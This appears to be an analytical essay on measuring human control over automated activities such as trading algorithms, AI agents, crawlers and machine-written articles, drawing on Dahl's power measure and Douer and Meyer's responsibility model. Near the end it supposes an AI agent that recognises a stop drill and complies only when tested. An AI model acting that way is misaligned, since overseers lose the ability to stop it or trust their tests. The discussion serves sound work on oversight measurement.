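Automated trading is also becoming less narrow. At least ten brokers and software suppliers connected AI agents to customers' live accounts in the first half of 2026, and no regulator had written rules specifically for this, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*. A review led by the FCA's Sheldon Mills recommended against rushing to write new rules. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since it relies on existing rules to cover the new systems. Those rules will probably work well for the orders themselves, which still have to pass a broker's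 limits.

The safeguards in trading offer less protection against what an agent does outside trading, because they depend on a gateway that the program can't avoid and on a firm that is responsible for every order. An agent that can act only through a broker is in much the same position as an older trading program, so the trading record is good evidence that people can stop it. The record is much weaker evidence for an agent that can also write code, contact people and open accounts.

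## How to measure who controls an automated activity

Past failures show how well people controlled a few systems when something went wrong. Measuring people's control over a system that hasn't failed requires a test, and each activity needs its own. The political scientist Robert Dahl explained why in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the local police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from staying too long. Dahl thought nobody could say who had more power, because there is no valid way to combine the number of people affected, the range of their actions and the change in the probability of those actions into a single scale.

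He made a similar criticism of a study of a Southern US city. The study had asked local leaders whom they would choose to decide on "a project", and inferred from their answers that a small group ran the city. But the people with the most influence over taxes may have had little influence over schools. Likewise, a fund manager may have close control over her fund's purchases and none over the bots that visit its website, so an average of the two would not accurately describe her control over either.

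### How much an instruction changes the outcome

In Dahl's definition, one person has power over another to the extent that he can get the other to do something he "would not otherwise do". If a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, they will comply, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends the same traffic down a side street does have power. Dahl's measure is a subtraction:

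power = probability of the outcome if the party acts − probability if the party doesn't act

In one example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1%, so the teacher's power is 0. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99%, so the teacher's power is 0.98.

Dahl limited his definition to relations between people, but the same subtraction, the chance of an action with a request minus the chance without it, also works for instructions to a program. Suppose programs place 90% of the orders at each of two funds. At the first, the chance of buying a certain share on a given day is 0.99 if the manager asks for it and 0.01 if she doesn't. At the second, the manager's request is one of hundreds of inputs to a learned strategy, and the chance is 0.55 with the request and 0.50 without it. The activity share is the same at both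 funds, but the first manager's score is 0.98 and the second's is 0.05.

The manager with the lower score might not notice the problem. After 100 requests, she would see about 55 purchases and might conclude that the program usually does what she wants, even though about 50 of those purchases would have happened without her requests.

A fund could estimate both probabilities by randomly choosing the days on which the manager makes the request. After 100 days with the request and 100 without, the effect of 0.98 would be accurate to within about 0.03. The effect of 0.05 would be accurate only to within about 0.14, so the trial couldn't show whether the manager had any influence. Weak control is therefore much harder to measure than strong control. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, the fund would need about 1,600 days of each kind, or nearly 13 years of trading.

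Dahl's measure shows how much influence one party has over one outcome. The scores of several people can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of control. For example, if a risk manager must also approve each purchase, she and the fund manager can each prevent almost all of them, and each scores about 0.98 as long as the other agrees.

### How much the automation leaves open

In many systems, a program recommends a decision and a person approves it. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate the person's share of such decisions. They use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty:

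entropy = −(sum of each outcome's probability × log₂ of that probability)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The human share is the uncertainty that remains once the automation's part is known, as a fraction of the total:

human share = entropy of the outcome, given the automation's part / entropy of the outcome

Suppose a bank officer signs every decision on a loan. A program recommends approval half the time, and the officer departs from its recommendation at random in 2% of cases. Before anyone sees the recommendation, the decision is as uncertain as a coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit. Afterwards, an observer can predict the decision with 98% confidence, and the remaining entropy is:

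0.98 × log₂(1/0.98) + 0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) = 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14

The officer's share is therefore about 0.14. It would be 0 if she always followed the program and 1 if she ignored it completely. She signs every decision in all three cases, so a rule that only requires a signature can't distinguish between them.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a hypothetical weapon that distinguishes targets from similar-looking objects and whose operator has the final say. If the operator makes the best possible use of all the information, her share depends mainly on how well she can tell the two apart compared with the program. Once the program is more than twice as good at this, her share falls below 20%, and at three times as good it is close to 0. They therefore call policies that promise to keep a human in the loop misleading, because these may give a person the duty to decide but little influence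 on the outcome.

An operator who disagrees with a program's designers about which errors are worse should rely on the program less. When the program was three times as good as the operator, a large disagreement raised her share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

The model does not account for time, so it assigns the operator the same share of control whether she has to approve each attack or only has a chance to abort it. In practice, approval of each decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

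The formula also doesn't suit delegated work. When a fund manager tells an execution algorithm what to buy, her instruction determines the algorithm's orders, and the orders determine the purchase. Because the orders alone are enough to predict the purchase, the formula gives her a share of 0, even though she chose what to buy. For delegated work, it makes more sense to calculate how much uncertainty about the purchase her instruction removes. If the managers of the two funds above make requests on half of all days, a request removes 92% of the uncertainty about whether the first fund buys and about 0.2% for the second.

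### Experiments with people and classification systems

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the predictions on 60 students. Each student played a factory inspector who had to reject defective items, which appeared on a screen as rectangles. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. A red or green light showed a classification system's verdict on each item. By changing the overlap, the researchers limited half of the students to about 69% accuracy on their own and the other half to about 87%. Every student worked with two systems, one about 69% accurate and the other about 87%.

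A second experiment, with 30 students, paired only the less accurate kind of participant with the more accurate kind of system. One version of the system weighed errors as the students did. The other had a much lower threshold for a red light, so it caught 99.6% of the defects but also flagged 65% of the intact items.

| Student | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
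| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | More accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | More accurate, low threshold | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 across the six rows, so the model ranked the situations well, but individual predictions can be far off even when the correlation is high. When less accurate students worked with a more accurate system, the model predicted a human share of 12%, while the measured shares were 46% and 43%. Douer and Meyer attribute the gap to students overestimating their own ability.

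These students would have done better by copying the light. On a measure of the ability to tell defective items from intact ones, the system alone scored 2.3 and the students who used it scored 2.0, so their influence made the decisions worse. A high human share is therefore not a goal in itself, since a bank could raise its officers' share simply by giving them a less accurate program.

The students judged their own contribution fairly well, with a correlation of 0.94 between their ratings and the measured shares. In a separate experiment on the oversight of a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between their actions and a crash than participants with one. Asking operators how much they contribute may therefore be an easy first check. But the students based their ratings largely on how good they thought the system was, so an operator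 who overestimates a system might underrate her own influence.

The experiments used a simple task, small groups and a time limit of 30 seconds per item, far longer than a trader would have for each child order. *Operator responsibility for outcomes*, by Douer, Redlich and Meyer, applied the formula outside the laboratory, to a common fault in the control room of a dairy factory. The formula works best where the system and its operators behave much the same from month to month. If a company keeps giving its AI model more of the work, as Anthropic did between February and August 2026, someone would have to recalculate the share often.

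### Random departures and copied codes

The bank officer's share of 0.14 came entirely from random departures. Rolling a fifty-sided die to reverse one recommendation in 50 would give the same share, and an officer who tossed a coin for every loan would have a share of 1. The formula counts anything the program can't predict as a human contribution, even if it serves nobody's purpose.

For single decisions, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added a measure of how reasonable an action was:

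reasonableness = e^(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action)

An officer who chooses the best available action scores 1. If rejecting a loan is worth 3 units less than approving it, a rejection scores about 0.05. The score would separate a well-founded veto from a random one, but it depends on the unit of value. If the bank halves the unit, the difference becomes 6 and the score falls to about 0.002. The bank would have to fix the unit beforehand and know what information the officer had at the time.

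Measures of human contribution to writing have a similar weakness. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes scoring a text by how much the person's prompt helps a language model predict it. If the text's surprisal, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well, is 100 without the prompt and 40 with it, the human contribution is 60%.

In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) found an easy way to inflate this score. They took prompts that gave only the title of a news article, added eight random codes and told the model to copy the codes into the text. A random code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt but very easy with it, so it adds a lot to the person's score. For one small model, the average score rose from 55% to 75%. In a smaller sample, the articles with random codes scored higher than articles written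 from a summary of the key ideas.

The score also depends on which prompt the evaluator sees. For another model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the evaluator had the full prompt and 15% when it had the prompt without the codes. Even a complete record doesn't show who wrote the prompt, since a person may have pasted it from another chatbot. Amin and colleagues prove that if this is possible, any method that uses only the transcript must in the worst case be wrong by at least half of the contribution it is measuring. They conclude that likelihood scores can't establish human contribution without evidence of how the text was produced. A publisher that wants to prove that people direct its articles would need drafts, notes or other records of the work.

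### Rare vetoes and missing comparisons

Averages can also hide a person's most important decision. Suppose a program evaluates 2,000 trades and recommends 1,000 of them. A risk manager approves 999, worth $10,000 each, and blocks a mistaken $50 million trade. Her share of control under the entropy formula is about 0.006, but she stopped 83% of the recommended spending. Weighting each decision by its value would help if somebody can estimate what the blocked trade would have done.

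The same applies to a rare failure to act. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to one trader's unauthorised deals after failing to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems. Even if its staff had handled every other warning that year correctly, the average would be a poor measure of their control over the loss. Douer and Meyer accept that nobody can calculate the entropy share for a single event, because one event doesn't provide the probabilities it requires.

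Dahl's measure depends on what would have happened without the request, which people seldom observe. He ran into this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. By that method, a senator who always guessed the winning side and joined it would have ranked among the most powerful, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon.

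Records can show a program obeying a fund manager's every instruction even when she is following the program. This happens if she looks at its forecast every morning and then asks for whatever it was about to buy. Dahl gives a similar example of a company president whose officials carry out every policy he announces, although the head of sales proposed each one to him first. To find out who directs the activity, an investigator needs to know who had the idea for each action and what would have happened without the instruction.

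This is easier with software than it was in the Senate. An investigator can run a copy of the program twice on the same recorded market data, once with the manager's request and once without it, to see how the request changes the program's orders. The test can't fully show how those orders would have changed the market, because the recorded prices don't respond to them.

### Measuring stopping and fallback

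Neither formula measures how quickly people can stop a system or what a stop would cost them. Four simpler measures would cover this:

- time to halt, from the start of the fault to the system's last action;
- loss before the halt;
- the share of the effects that people later reverse;
- the cost of running the activity without the system.

Time to halt should include the time people take to notice the fault and decide what to do. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, an overseer can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has enough control to carry it out. A drill that begins when someone presses the kill switch tests only whether staff have that control, but Knight's staff mainly lacked an understanding of when action was needed.

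Suppose a faulty program loses $100,000 a minute. Staff need six minutes to notice, three to decide and one to cancel the program's orders, so the firm loses $1 million. A kill switch that worked in one second instead of a minute would save about $98,000, while an alarm that let staff notice after one minute would save $500,000. Measuring each stage separately shows the firm where to spend money. Losses can also speed up, so the firm should record the loss as well as the time.

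The share of trading reversed depends on whether people count the trades or add up their value. If an exchange cancels 900 small trades worth $9 million and lets 100 large ones worth $91 million stand, it has reversed 90% of the trades but only 9% of their value.

The most direct way to measure the effects of doing without a system is to switch it off for a planned period. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls it a *handover* when people take over because an AI system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. During a practice handover, the owner can record how much work gets done, how many errors people make and how much more the work costs.

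Repeating the exercise would also show whether dependence is growing. Suppose a program handles all 1,000 of a trading desk's daily orders. In a practice handover, five traders manage 200 orders by hand. A year later, only two of them still know how to do this, and they manage 80. The program's activity share was 100% in both years, but the desk's fallback capacity fell from 20% to 8% of daily orders. A one-day exercise would still understate the harm from a long interruption.

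All these tests assume that the system behaves in a test as it would in real use. This is reasonable for a VWAP program, which can't recognise a drill. A more capable AI agent might recognise one and comply only when it is being tested. If a system stops in 100 drills out of 100, the owner can be about 95% confident that it would fail to stop less than 3% of the time, but only if the system can't tell a real emergency from a drill. Running drills unannounced during ordinary work makes them harder to tell apart. It is safer still to have a stop that doesn't need the system's cooperation, such as having the broker reject all its orders, and to measure how long that takes.

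### Four activities compared

The table assesses four automated activities on goal-setting, response to instructions, stopping and fallback. It describes the control held by whoever runs the system, except where it mentions website owners. "Evidence" means a rule, an incident or a test supports the cell, and "judgement" means the cell is based on how such systems normally work.

| Activity | Goal-setting | Response to instructions | Stopping | Fallback |
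|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution algorithm | Evidence: a trader chooses what to buy or sell and how much | Evidence: Citigroup's program followed even a mistaken order | Evidence: took 14 minutes at Citigroup and 45 at Knight | Judgement: use another broker or trade by hand, at a higher cost |
| Market maker | Evidence: at four Dutch trading firms, people decided how programs act on forecasts | Judgement: strong for written rules, less certain for learned forecasts | Evidence: EU rules require a kill switch; judgement: it works quickly | Judgement: easy for one firm to stop, costly for the market if many do |
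| AI crawler | Judgement: the company decides what to collect | Judgement: strong for the company; evidence: mixed for website owners | Judgement: easy for the company; evidence: owners can block some crawlers | Judgement: use existing collections or buy data |
| Machine-written article site | Judgement: the publisher chooses the subjects and decides to publish | Evidence: models copied 65–99% of requested codes | Judgement: easy to stop publishing, hard to recall copies | Judgement: hire writers or publish less |

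The evidence varies in quality. The four Dutch firms were not necessarily market makers, and the study of them is from 2022. Citigroup and Knight are in the table because their programs caused trouble, so their halt times may be atypical. Nobody has published Dahl's difference for any of the trading programs or crawlers discussed here, although a firm could estimate it for its own program in a test environment within days.

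The result for written articles comes closest to a direct measurement. Amin and colleagues asked seven models to include eight random codes, and the models reproduced between 65% and 99% of them exactly. A particular random code has almost no chance of appearing without the request, so Dahl's difference is also between about 0.65 and 0.99. But copying a code is easy. A publisher would care more about whether the model obeys an instruction to include only claims that a named source supports, and the result for codes doesn't show that.

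The crawler's row depends most on whose control is in question. Dahl's measure suits the relationship between a website owner and the company that runs the crawler because that relationship is between people. If a crawler would visit a page on 90% of days without a robots.txt request to stay away and on 60% with one, the owner's influence is 0.30. An owner could estimate this by changing the file at random intervals and comparing visits, but the estimate would miss bots that hide their identity.

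The fallback column contains no evidence. Trading firms, AI companies and publishers could supply some by switching a system off for a day and publishing what they lost as a result.
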